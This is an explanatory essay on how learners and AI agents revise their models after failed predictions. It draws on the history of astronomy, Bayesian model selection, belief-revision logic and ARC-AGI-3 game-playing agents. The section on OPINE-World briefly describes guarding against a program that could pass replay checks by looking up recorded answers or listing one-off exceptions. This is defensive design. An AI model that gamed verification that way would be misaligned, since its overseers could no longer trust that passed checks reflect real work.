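# When an AI System's Predictions Fail: Lower Confidence, Added Exceptions or a Rebuilt Model

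## Three ways to respond to a failed prediction

When a system's prediction fails, the system can hold the same prediction less firmly, add an exception for the case that went wrong, or rebuild the model that the prediction came from. The choice matters for AI because many AI systems now learn how their surroundings work, act on what they have learned, and encounter observations, messages or new training data that conflict with what they predicted or believed. Philosophers of science have argued about the same choice for more than a century, and their standard examples involve the planets Uranus and Mercury.

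Early in the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard calculated tables predicting the position of Uranus, but the planet strayed from them. The tables relied on Newton's mechanics and law of gravitation, and on the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Astronomers questioned the number of planets rather than Newton's laws. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched for it from the Berlin Observatory at Le Verrier's request and found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

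Le Verrier later tried the same approach with Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, moves forward faster than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, lay between Mercury and the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported a black dot crossing the Sun's face, and Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet called Vulcan. When Vulcan failed to cross the Sun on the dates he gave, he adjusted its orbit and gave new ones. Astronomers kept looking for it at eclipses until 1908. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime, accounted for the extra 43 arcseconds without another planet.

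The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the two stories to illustrate a point made by the physicist Pierre Duhem. Nobody can predict an orbit from the law of gravitation alone. The prediction also requires a list of bodies, their masses, assumptions about telescopes and much else, so a wrong prediction shows that the law or one of these assumptions is false, but not which. Le Verrier relied on his earlier success to decide what was wrong, and it misled him.

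### The three responses and the blur between them

A *confidence revision* changes how confident a system is in a prediction without changing the model that produced it. For example, an astronomer in 1870 might have still computed Mercury's orbit from Newton's laws but trusted the result less. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics that represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose and carried out experiments to tell them apart, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis without changing its content.

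An *exception* is a special case added to cover the failure while the old rule still governs everything else. For example, astronomers could have kept Newton's laws for every planet but added 43 arcseconds per century to the predicted advance of Mercury's perihelion. A *structural revision* changes the variables, relations or procedure a system uses to compute its predictions. General relativity revised the theory of gravity in this way, which changed the predicted orbit of every planet, including those with no known discrepancy, although the changes shrink rapidly with distance from the Sun.

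Neptune is harder to classify because the answer depends on how much one counts as the model. By the definitions above, adding an eighth planet changed the structure of the solar system model, because the planet was a new variable. It has mass, so it should pull on other bodies besides Uranus, and it should be visible through a good enough telescope. The law of gravitation stayed the same, so the new planet looks like a patch compared with relativity.

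The other boundaries are not sharp either. If someone notices that several exceptions share a condition and adds it to the rule, that condition becomes a variable. Reweighting can also change the variables behind a prediction. If a learner holds two models and the evidence moves most of the probability from one to the other, its next prediction comes from different variables. But reweighting cannot take a learner outside its *hypothesis space*, the set of models it can consider. One unresolved challenge King lists is how a machine could invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

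The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a general reason to expect no sharp lines between these responses. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edge, so a surprise leaves a wide choice of which beliefs to revise. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Quine, a belief is central only in the sense that people are reluctant to revise it, and reluctance comes in degrees.

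### What people do with anomalous data

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, the educational psychologists Chinn and Brewer (1993) sorted cases from the history of science and from classrooms into seven kinds of response to data that a person's theory cannot explain.

| Response | One of Chinn and Brewer's examples |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Luis Alvarez had reported a layer rich in iridium as evidence that a meteor or comet caused a mass extinction. At a later conference on extinctions, which he attended, nobody mentioned iridium. |
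| Reject the data | Students saw two meters show the same current on either side of a light bulb, and blamed the apparatus. |
| Exclude the data from the theory's domain | Children who believed that blocks balance at their middle declared blocks with lead hidden at one end impossible to balance. |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Newtonian astronomers assumed that Mercury's orbit would someday yield to an explanation within Newton's theory. |
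| Reinterpret the data | Critics of Alvarez accepted the iridium and suggested that it had seeped down from the limestone above. |
| Make peripheral changes to the theory | An opponent of Galileo conceded that he saw mountains on the Moon, and embedded them in a perfect sphere of transparent crystal. |
| Change the theory | Chemists gave up phlogiston for Lavoisier's oxygen. |

The first five responses leave the theory unchanged. Adding exceptions belongs to the sixth, peripheral change. Chinn and Brewer describe a very common form of this called subtyping, in which a person who meets a zebra without stripes divides zebras into striped and stripeless ones and goes on as before. The seventh response, a change in core beliefs, is the human counterpart of structural revision. Astronomers responded to the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in different ways. Those who waited were holding the data in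 abeyance, while Le Verrier made a peripheral change by proposing the planet Vulcan.

Confidence revision has no row of its own. *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), a later test of the list, added an eighth response, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid, but this is doubt about the evidence rather than the theory. Research Outreach's *Conceptual change* (2022) reports that a review by Patrice Potvin, a professor of science education in Montréal, combined several such lists into 11 responses, including "belief decrease", or weakened belief in the theory. Belief can also increase when it should fall. One student in Chinn and Brewer's research read data meant to contradict the meteor theory, wrote that the data proved it further, and gave it a higher rating than before.

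Potvin's main finding is that learners change theories more successfully after a contradiction if they already had an alternative in mind, a "plan B", even one they did not prefer at first. This looks like the human version of the limit on reweighting, since an alternative already in the hypothesis space is much easier to adopt than one the learner must first invent.

### Core and belt, in theories and in AI systems

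Chinn and Brewer took their distinction between peripheral and core changes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In the 1960s, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of central claims inside a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, scientists attribute the failure to the belt. In Newton's programme, the core consists of the laws of mechanics and gravitation, and the belt consists of assumptions about which bodies exist, where they are and how the instruments work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that the core is so hard to refute because it doesn't by itself predict what anyone will see in the night sky, and because scientists have decided not to let it be refuted.

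Lakatos told a story in his lectures about how long this can go on. A planet strays from its predicted path. The Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is disturbing it, and astronomers build a bigger telescope to look. They find nothing, so the Newtonian proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and they send up a satellite. The satellite detects no cloud, so the Newtonian questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments, still without revising the law of gravitation.

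Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to protect the core of a theory, provided that their changes to the belt of assumptions around it were productive. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something the previous one did not and at least some of those predictions come true. Otherwise, he called it degenerating. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (Kitajima 2025) treats the prediction of Neptune as a textbook case of progress. The opposite extreme is a theory on which, in Lakatos's phrase, "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones". This purely adds exceptions, accounting for seventeen failures and predicting nothing about an eighteenth body. Lakatos tolerated even this as long as scientists kept treating the seventeen as problems to solve. His test takes time to give a result, so when Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, it looked as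 good as Neptune had.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. It surveys more than 400 works on *world models*, a system's representations of how its surroundings work, which it can use to predict the results of actions. The paper sorts the capabilities into three levels: predicting one step ahead, simulating many steps, and revising the model when predictions fail. For the third level, it borrows Lakatos's terms. An AI system's hard core is its architecture and its inductive biases, the built-in leanings that make it learn some patterns more readily than others. Its protective belt is its learned parameters, the numbers that training sets. Gradient steps, the small corrections by which a network learns, mostly adjust the belt. If errors persist and follow a pattern, the whole class of models may be too narrow, and the core may need changing,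 for instance with a new module or constraint.

Chu and colleagues call their philosophical parallels heuristic and say they are not one-to-one. The loosest parallel is between a neural network's parameters and the belt of a scientific theory. The belt in a Newtonian's theory holds facts about particular bodies, but a network's parameters hold nearly everything it has learned, including general procedures. Two networks with the same architecture can reach the same answers by different procedures, and further training can replace one procedure with another. That replacement is a structural revision by the definition used here, even though it happens entirely within the parameters, the supposed belt. The core is also protected for different reasons. Scientists choose to protect a theory's core and can change their minds, as they did about Newton's, whereas a network's architecture usually stays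 the same because engineers chose it before training and gradient steps don't change it.

### Where the change can lie

For an AI system, it therefore helps to ask where a change happened as well as what kind of change it was. The *mechanism*, the process that produces a prediction, can lie in four places, and more than one of them may contribute to a single answer.

Suppose an online shop uses an *agent*, a language model that repeatedly chooses an action or tool and reads the result. The agent tells customers that parcels to Norway take three days, but they take eight because they have to clear customs. A customer writes to complain.

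Reading the complaint does not change the model's weights, which are its learned parameters. Changing them would require further training, and the change would affect every later conversation. The complaint is now part of the context, the text the model is currently reading, so the agent may well answer "eight days" for the rest of that conversation. The next customer starts a fresh conversation and gets "three" again, unless the agent has saved a note, such as a line in a file that its software loads each time. A note lasts as long as the file does, but it works only if the software loads it and the model takes it into account. The agent may also be able to edit program code, such as a small delivery calculator. Code applies the same rule on every run, and a person can read the rule.

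So the agent's context has changed and its weights have not, while changes to its notes and code depend on what the agent did. To reach the third level described by Chu and colleagues, a system must turn its fixes into lasting assets, such as rules, parsers or tests, because a patch in the context disappears. It must also check each update before relying on it and be able to undo it. How long a change lasts is separate from what kind of change it is, since a note, a context or a program can each hold either a bare exception or a better general rule.

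The three responses can lead to different predictions in the next unfamiliar case. Suppose one version of the agent saved the note "Norway: eight days", and another edited the calculator to add five days whenever a parcel has to clear customs. Both now give the right answer for Norway, so a manager who checks only Norway will see no difference. But for an order from Switzerland, where parcels must also clear customs, the first agent predicts three days and the second predicts eight. A third agent, which only became less sure of its estimates, might predict three days and suggest allowing for delays. Any of these responses could turn out to be the sensible one. If a snowstorm delayed the Norwegian parcels, the customs rule is false, and the second agent will apply it to Switzerland too.

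Only an *unseen case* can distinguish such agents by their answers. This is a case that differs from everything they saw, including the evidence that contradicted their predictions. Even then, the answers are limited evidence of what happened inside the agents. The next section quantifies the difference using a lamp, a button and a fan. In astronomy, starlight provided an unseen case. General relativity predicted that stars close to the Sun in the sky would appear shifted by a particular amount, while Newton's physics gives a smaller shift or none. Photographs of the May 1919 eclipse supported general relativity's prediction. An astronomer who had added an exception for Mercury to Newton's theory would have predicted Mercury's orbit correctly but not the shift in the stars' positions.

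## A worked example: a lamp, a button and a fan

Suppose a small program learns to predict whether pressing a button will light a lamp. It also records whether a fan in the same room is running. For the first 20 presses the fan is off, and the lamp lights every time. Someone then switches on the fan and presses the button 10 more times, and the lamp stays dark every time. Four versions of the program receive these 30 presses and respond differently. Each version's model fits in a line or two, so anyone can read what changed.

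All four versions start with a uniform prior on the lamp's reliability, the chance that a press works, which means they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, if a button has worked on s of n presses, the probability that it works on the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes in 20 presses, every version gives the lamp a 21/22 chance of lighting, or about 0.95, and their predictions start to differ when the failures begin.

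The one-rate learner uses all thirty presses to calculate a single reliability figure, which falls to 21/32, or 0.66. The oddities learner lists the ten failures as exceptions, leaves them out of the calculation and still predicts 0.95. The fan learner adds "unless the fan is on" to its rule and keeps separate figures of 0.95 with the fan off and 1/12, or 0.08, with it on. The load learner infers that any heavy load on the circuit cuts the current to the lamp, and that the fan is a heavy load. It ends up with the same two figures as the fan learner, but they depend on whether there is a heavy load on the circuit.

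| Learner | Fan off | Fan on | Heater on in place of the fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-rate | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Oddities | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fan | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Load | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The one-rate learner has revised only its confidence. If people keep the fan on for a third of all presses, the lamp will light about two thirds of the time, so 0.66 is right on average even though it is wrong for each individual press. The oddities learner has added exceptions in their simplest form, and it will predict each new failure with the fan on no better than it predicted the first.

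The fan learner is harder to classify because its clause is worded like an exception. The clause is also a small structural revision, since it makes the fan a variable in the rule and covers future presses as well as the ten that failed. The load learner makes a larger revision by adding a new quantity that links the appliance to the lamp.

The fan and load learners fit the thirty presses equally well, and more presses with the same fan would never distinguish them. A single press with the heater on would give strong evidence. The load learner assigns a probability of 11/12 to the lamp staying dark, and the fan learner assigns 1/22, so a dark lamp would favor the load rule by about 20 to 1. A lit lamp would favor the fan rule by about 11 to 1. A battery-powered fan would also distinguish them. It puts no load on the circuit, so the load rule predicts that the lamp will light, while the fan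 rule predicts that it will stay dark.

### How evidence can favor a new structure

The example so far stipulates the four responses. A learner could also consider several models at once and use the evidence to choose among them. In *Structure and strength in causal induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) distinguish whether a possible cause has any effect from how strong that effect is. The first is a question about structure, and they answer it with a *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Multiplying the learner's earlier odds for the two hypotheses by the Bayes factor gives the odds it should hold after seeing the data.

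The rival hypotheses for the lamp are "one reliability" and "the fan matters". Under "one reliability", a uniform prior makes every total from 0 to 30 successes equally likely, so a total of exactly 20 has probability 1/31. Twenty successes and ten failures can come in 30,045,015 orders, which are all equally likely if the fan makes no difference. The record is one of those orders, so its probability is 1/(31 × 30,045,015), or about 1 in 931 million.

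Under "the fan matters", the lamp has two separate reliabilities, each with its own uniform prior. Twenty successes out of twenty have a probability of 1/21, and ten failures out of ten have a probability of 1/11. Dividing one result by the other gives the Bayes factor:

(1/21 × 1/11) ÷ 1/(31 × 30,045,015) = 931,395,465 / 231 = 4,032,015

So the record is about 4.03 million times more probable if the fan matters than if it doesn't. Griffiths and Tenenbaum use a slightly different formula for causes that prevent an effect, in which the cause can only lower the original reliability. With uniform priors, their formula gives about 4.2 million for the lamp, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

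Now suppose the learner gave "the fan matters" a prior probability of only one in a million. After thirty presses, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favor of that hypothesis. The next table shows how uneven the change is. Its last column gives the prediction of a learner that averages over both hypotheses, weighting each by its current probability.

| Failures with the fan on | Bayes factor for "the fan matters" | One-rate learner's prediction, fan on | Averaging learner's prediction, fan on |
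|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | about 11,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 8 | about 477,000 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 10 | about 4,032,000 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

For the first five failures, the averaging learner behaves almost exactly like one that is only losing confidence, so an observer who stopped there could not tell that it can revise its structure. The ninth failure moves the odds past even in favor of the new structure. By the tenth, the learner's prediction for the fan-off condition, which had fallen to 0.75 after seven failures, is back up to 0.90. The learner applies the same arithmetic rule at every press, including the one where the favored structure changes.

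Bayes factors also penalize needless structure. If the lamp had lit on all ten presses with the fan on, "one reliability" would have given the record a probability of 1/31, against 1/231 for "the fan matters". The simpler hypothesis would have been favored by about 7 to 1, because the model with two reliabilities spreads its probability over many records that did not occur. Statisticians sometimes call this penalty the Occam factor, as Holyoak notes in *Induction as model selection* (2008).

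People seem to weigh evidence about structure in a similar way. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reanalyzed an experiment by Buehner and Cheng in which participants judged a possible cause after 16 trials. The logarithm of the Bayes factor correlated with their average judgments at 0.97, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 for two standard measures of causal strength. The difference was clearest when the effect had been equally common with and without the cause. Both strength measures give all such cases the same score, but people were more confident that the cause did nothing when the effect never occurred than when it nearly always did. The Bayes factor shows the same pattern. If an effect nearly always happens anyway, a cause has little room to make it more common, so seeing no difference is only weak evidence against the cause.

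If the learner gives "the fan matters" a prior probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by four million is still zero. The same is true of hypotheses that nobody wrote into the program. Ordinary updating can therefore revise the model's structure, but only toward a structure that is already in the learner's hypothesis space.

### Noticing that every available model is wrong

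More data doesn't help a learner whose hypothesis space contains only "one reliability". After 3,000 presses in the same proportions, it would assign 95% probability to the reliability being between 0.65 and 0.68, even though no press has a reliability in that range.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes this as a general feature of Bayesian learning. When the truth lies outside the hypothesis space, the learner's probabilities tend to concentrate on the available models that make the data most probable, and these may be far from the truth. The posterior probabilities, which the learner holds after seeing the data, don't show this because they only compare the available models with one another. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis isn't enough, since someone would have to specify how probable it makes the data.

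Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking the model from outside with a *posterior predictive check*. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many new data sets of the same size as the real one, and checks whether the real one would look unusual among them. For the lamp, each simulation draws a reliability from the range that the thirty presses support, mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, and then simulates thirty presses with it. The lamp lights on every fan-off press and on none of the others in only about 1 in 275 million such simulations. A simpler calculation takes the ten failures as given and gives the probability that they would all fall on the ten fan-on presses by chance, which is 1 in 30,045,015. Either figure indicates that there is something badly wrong with the "one reliability" model.

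The result depends on what the statistician chooses to compare. Counting failures alone would not reveal the problem, because the fitted model predicts about ten in thirty presses, and ten occurred. The statistician has to think of looking at the fan, or at least at the order of events. Even if the program had never recorded the fan, the ten failures would still have come in one unbroken run. If ten failures fall at random among thirty presses, the chance of that is about 1 in 1.4 million. The learner's designer could therefore tell from the order alone that the model was wrong, without yet knowing why.

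Unlike a Bayes factor, a check doesn't need a rival hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi think this is closer to how science works. They point to Newtonian physics at the start of the twentieth century, when the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies made it clear that the theory had to change, although nobody had relativity or quantum mechanics yet.

Their own research gives a more everyday example. Gelman and a colleague studied how redrawing electoral districts affects the partisan bias of US state legislatures. The usual model assumes that redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. When they plotted the data against the fitted model, the two did not match. Bias before an election predicted bias afterwards much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. They then let the strength of that relation differ between the two groups, which is the same kind of step as giving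 the lamp a separate reliability for the fan. The new model led them to a different conclusion, that redistricting mainly reduced partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favored. They had no rival model when they found the mismatch, and the graph also helped them see where to look for a better one.

A check like this shows that the model fails, and sometimes how, but a person or another procedure still has to propose the replacement.

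### Whether a wider prior removes the problem

Many Bayesians would say that this exaggerates the difference between updating a model and replacing it. On their view, a designer should give some probability from the start to every model the learner might later consider, so that replacing a model is just updating at a higher level. The statistician Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote as an opponent, likewise argues that anyone willing to entertain further models should enlarge the space of models and compute probabilities over all of it.

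Hierarchical Bayesian models work this way. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains them with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties twenty bags of marbles and finds that ten hold only black marbles and ten hold only white ones. If they then draw one black marble from a new bag, they can conclude that the rest of that bag is almost certainly black. They have learned what each of the twenty bags holds, and also that marbles in the same bag tend to match. Kemp and colleagues call this general knowledge an overhypothesis, and it determines which hypotheses about the next bag are plausible. If the twenty bags had all held mixtures, one black marble would have been weak evidence about the rest of the new bag. A conventional learner, whose general assumptions are fixed, draws the same conclusion about the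 new bag in both cases.

The same method would raise the low prior probability that the fan matters. Suppose a hierarchical learner has already studied 100 other gadgets and found that a nearby appliance affected 30 of them. Starting from a uniform prior about how common such effects are, it now assigns a probability of 31/102, or about 0.30, to an effect from the fan, instead of one in a million. The first failure with the fan on has a Bayes factor of 11, which raises the odds that the fan matters to nearly 5 to 1. Without the experience of other gadgets, the learner would need nine more failures to reach similar odds.

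*The discovery of structural form* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2008) extends the idea to whole types of structure. Its learner takes data about a set of things, such as animals and their features, and searches for the best way to organize them. It chooses among eight forms, including separate clusters, a chain, a ring and a tree, while also working out where each animal belongs within the form. The score for each candidate is the product of how well the structure explains the data, how probable the structure is given its form, and how probable the form is. With only a few features, the learner sorted the animals into disconnected clusters, but it switched to a single tree when given more, a result Holyoak singles out in a commentary on the work.

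This switch was a confidence revision at the top level and a structural one lower down, so to that extent the Bayesians are right that the distinction is one of level. At the top, the learner only moved probability from one form to another, and it had both forms from the start. Lower down, where it would predict whether an animal has some unfamiliar feature, the relations behind the prediction changed completely.

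But the top level still has to be given a list of possible forms. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, point out that Kemp and Tenenbaum's learner can discover only the forms on its list, and that real domains often deviate from all of them. They replaced the list with a prior over all possible graphs, which lowers a graph's score for each connection it contains. On artificial data, their learner recovered a ring of trees, which is not among Kemp and Tenenbaum's forms, in all ten runs. On real data about 33 animals, it found a backbone much like the earlier tree, with additional links across the branches, even though nothing in its starting assumptions resembled a tree.

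This is a real gain, but nobody can search all those graphs exhaustively, so Lake and colleagues use shortcuts that may miss the best one. On one of their artificial structures, a flat network, the learner found the exact graph in only three of ten runs. The space also contains only ways of connecting the given objects, so a prior over connections would not help a lamp program that had never recorded the fan.

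Part of the disagreement is over words. Kemp and colleagues point out that "hypothesis space" can mean the models a learner is considering now, or every state of knowledge it could reach on any possible input. Only the first can grow as the learner works, since the second is fixed by definition. Gelman and Shalizi object to the idea that anyone could write down a big enough space in the second sense. They think that including every model compatible with what a scientist already knows would produce something nobody could compute or interpret. Instead, they enlarge their own models when a check fails.

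For the lamp, that seems the better description of what a designer would do. A designer who suspects appliances in advance should put them in the prior, and ordinary updating will then handle the fan. Otherwise, the designer needs a way to find out that the prior is missing something.

### Changing beliefs as little as possible

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a logical theory of how to revise beliefs when new information contradicts them, known by their initials as AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. The agent either holds a belief or does not, so the theory has no direct counterpart to a drop from 0.95 to 0.66.

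AGM defines three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what is left. Revision adds a sentence while keeping the set consistent, which the agent can do by first removing the sentence's negation and then adding the sentence. How much the agent should give up is controversial. AGM requires the agent to keep as much as possible. Under one of its rules, Recovery, an agent who gives up a belief and later takes it back should regain everything lost with it.

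Suppose a program holds a separate belief about each press, that it will light the lamp, and then press 21 fails. The smallest change is to give up the belief about press 21 and keep the others. After ten failures, the program has made ten such changes and still expects press 31 to work. By making the smallest change each time, it has become the oddities learner. A program that held only the general law "every press lights the lamp" would have to drop that law and would then make no prediction at all.

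Gärdenfors added a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry. An agent that must give up a belief should generally give up a single fact before a law of nature, because laws explain more. For the lamp, this might mean keeping the law and doubting that anyone had really pressed the button, which is sensible after one failure but less so after ten.

Minimal change can also restore beliefs that have no remaining evidence. In one counterexample to Recovery, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she had a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Recovery as the most debated rule in the field, and researchers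 are still looking for a plausible substitute within the original framework.

Another of the encyclopedia's examples is directly relevant to the fan and load learners. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same conclusions follow from both men's beliefs. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it.

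Abe and Bob differed in which of their beliefs depended on which, and a list of what each believed beforehand would not have shown this. The fan learner and the load learner differ in the same way. Both predict a dark lamp whenever the fan is on, but if they are told that this fan runs on batteries, only the load learner has a reason to change its prediction.

### Evidence that every model rules out

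A learner can encounter evidence that is impossible under every model it considers. Suppose a program considers only the model "the lamp lights on every press", and then the lamp fails to light. To apply Bayes' rule, the program must divide the probability of that failure under its model by the total probability of the failure. Both are zero, so the rule gives no answer. This problem differs from giving a hypothesis a prior of zero, though the two often occur together.

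*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents in this position. Each agent has beliefs about *causal models*, which are sets of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. The agent acts by setting some variables and observing what follows, and it chooses actions for their payoff and for what it might learn from them. To handle observations it had considered impossible, the agent has a *conditional probability system*, which assigns a set of probabilities to every possible collection of models, including collections to which the agent currently gives zero probability.

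When an observation arrives, the agent discards every model that could not have produced it. If some of the models it believed in survive, it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. If none do, it switches to the fallback probabilities the system assigns to the remaining models. The agent need not have foreseen any of this. Halpern and colleagues treat the fallback beliefs as an outside analyst's description of how the agent would react.

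A story about colonial India illustrates what can happen. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the number of snakes to fall. Locals start breeding cobras to collect the money, some escape, and the snake population grows. The governor's model left out breeding, so it gave this result no chance. He abandons that model, adopts the true one and withdraws the bounty. He reaches the true model because the example gives him a fallback that puts all its weight on it. With another fallback, he could have moved to a second false model that also explained the extra snakes.

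In another example, the members of an imaginary tribe believe that the sun will rise only if they perform a ritual before dawn. They have never missed a day. If they skipped the ritual once, the sun would rise anyway and show that their model is wrong, but the model predicts a terrible outcome, so they never skip it. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the best action under the agent's beliefs produces only observations that fit those beliefs. They prove that if chance plays no part and the true model is among those the agent's system covers, the agent always ends up in a steady state, though it may be wrong forever, as the tribe is.

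When chance does play a part, the agent may never settle on a model. Suppose it can choose left or right, and each pays off half the time. The agent considers only two models. In one, right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%; in the other, the figures are reversed. If it keeps choosing right, it sees payoffs half the time, as the second model predicts. It comes to believe that model, in which left is better, and switches to left. Left also pays off half the time, as the first model predicts, so the agent switches back. It alternates forever and never reaches the truth, because neither of the models it considers is correct.

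No single observation is impossible under either of this agent's models, so the agent never uses its fallback beliefs. A posterior predictive check of the kind Gelman and Shalizi recommend would reveal the problem. If the agent had tried each side 100 times and collected 50 payoffs from each, each model would have failed the check badly on one side. When the true rate is 75%, the chance of 50 or fewer payoffs in 100 tries is less than one in ten million.

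The paper's last proposal is an agent that allows for being wrong in ways it cannot describe. For each action, the agent estimates the chance of seeing something that none of its models can explain, and it assigns a value to such a discovery. It can then choose an action partly because it might lead to one. Halpern and colleagues note that this motive is strong only when the familiar options give poor results. For example, an agent that has learned that the lamp works whenever the fan is off would have little reason to plug in a heater.

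## Agents that write their model of a game as a program

The lamp learners could choose only among models that someone had written down for them, whereas a language model that writes code can propose any rule it can express as a program. Several research groups have built agents that play an unfamiliar game, write the rules they infer as Python code, and edit the code when a prediction fails. The old and new versions of the program are both saved, so a reader can compare them line by line and see whether the agent changed a number, added a special case or rewrote a rule.

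### Games without instructions

Most of these agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of possible actions. Nobody tells it what the actions do or what counts as winning. Later levels often add objects or rules, so a model that worked on level 1 may fail on level 2.

The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people who are also new to the game. For each level the agent completes, the formula divides the median person's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026, *OPINE-World*), so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with seven levels, an agent that clears only the first can earn at most 1/28 of the total,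 or 3.6%. Every experiment uses actions, so the agent cannot simply try everything.

Language models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on unpublished games. In the most common failure, a model learned what an action did but didn't use that to work out the game's rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by the fourth step that one action turned a container and by the sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris or Breakout.

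In a third kind of failure, success on one level hid an error that the next, unseen level exposed. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions while using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus changed its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

Some of these failures may have come from forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead, the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A model cannot revise a theory it no longer has access to, and saving the theory as a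 program is one way to keep it available.

### From a failed prediction to a new program

OPINE-World, which Courtis and colleagues built around Claude Opus 4.8, records tentative explanations and open questions in English notes. It also keeps a tally of what happened to each type of object after each action, and a Python program that recognizes objects, predicts the next state and rewards, and plans.

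The program predicts the result of each move, and the system records the move and compares the prediction with what the game shows. If the two differ, the agent drops the rest of its plan and treats the move as a counterexample. It may play up to five more moves to collect related failures. Then Claude revises the program, and the system replays the whole history through the new version. The program has to reproduce every recorded reward and the relevant parts of every recorded state. If it gets any of them wrong, that failure becomes another counterexample and Claude tries again. The system rejects any program that refers to the file holding the history, since such a program could pass by looking up the answers.

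A program could still pass by listing an exception for each failure, so on some rounds a separate critic reads code that has already passed and looks for constants that fit only one layout and unsupported generalizations. If the existing evidence supports a fix, Claude repairs the code. Otherwise, the criticism goes into the notes as something to test.

The notes from one run show the agent revising its rule for a kind of gate that slid when a character stepped on a plate. Its first rule was that such a gate, once triggered, stayed where it was forever. This rule passed every replay until level 5. On levels 2 and 3, no character had pressed a plate twice in a way that would test it, so the history was equally consistent with a gate that switched back on every second press. A double press on level 5 showed that the gate did switch back, and the agent replaced the old rule with the switching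 one. It kept its rule for another kind of gate. The revision was structural because the new rule changed the predicted result of a second press on any plate of that kind, including those on levels the agent had already finished.

The same process can correct a mistaken goal. In a game with three cups, the agent expected to win by filling all of them. All three filled at once, as planned, but no reward came. The agent wrote down that filling the cups was not the winning condition.

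### Finding a missing variable

The tally helps the system decide what to test and which variables might be missing. Because ARC-AGI-3 games contain no chance, the model must be overlooking something if the same action on the same type of object has different results. A system that assumes this can't respond as the one-rate learner did, by concluding from a mixed record that the lamp works two thirds of the time.

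The system measures how mixed a record is by its *entropy*. With two possible results, entropy is 1 when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. To estimate the probabilities, the system adds one to each count. With two results, this is the (s + 1)/(n + 2) rule the lamp learners used. The system then multiplies the entropy by the number of observations to get the total unexplained entropy, and gives the groups with the highest totals to Claude.

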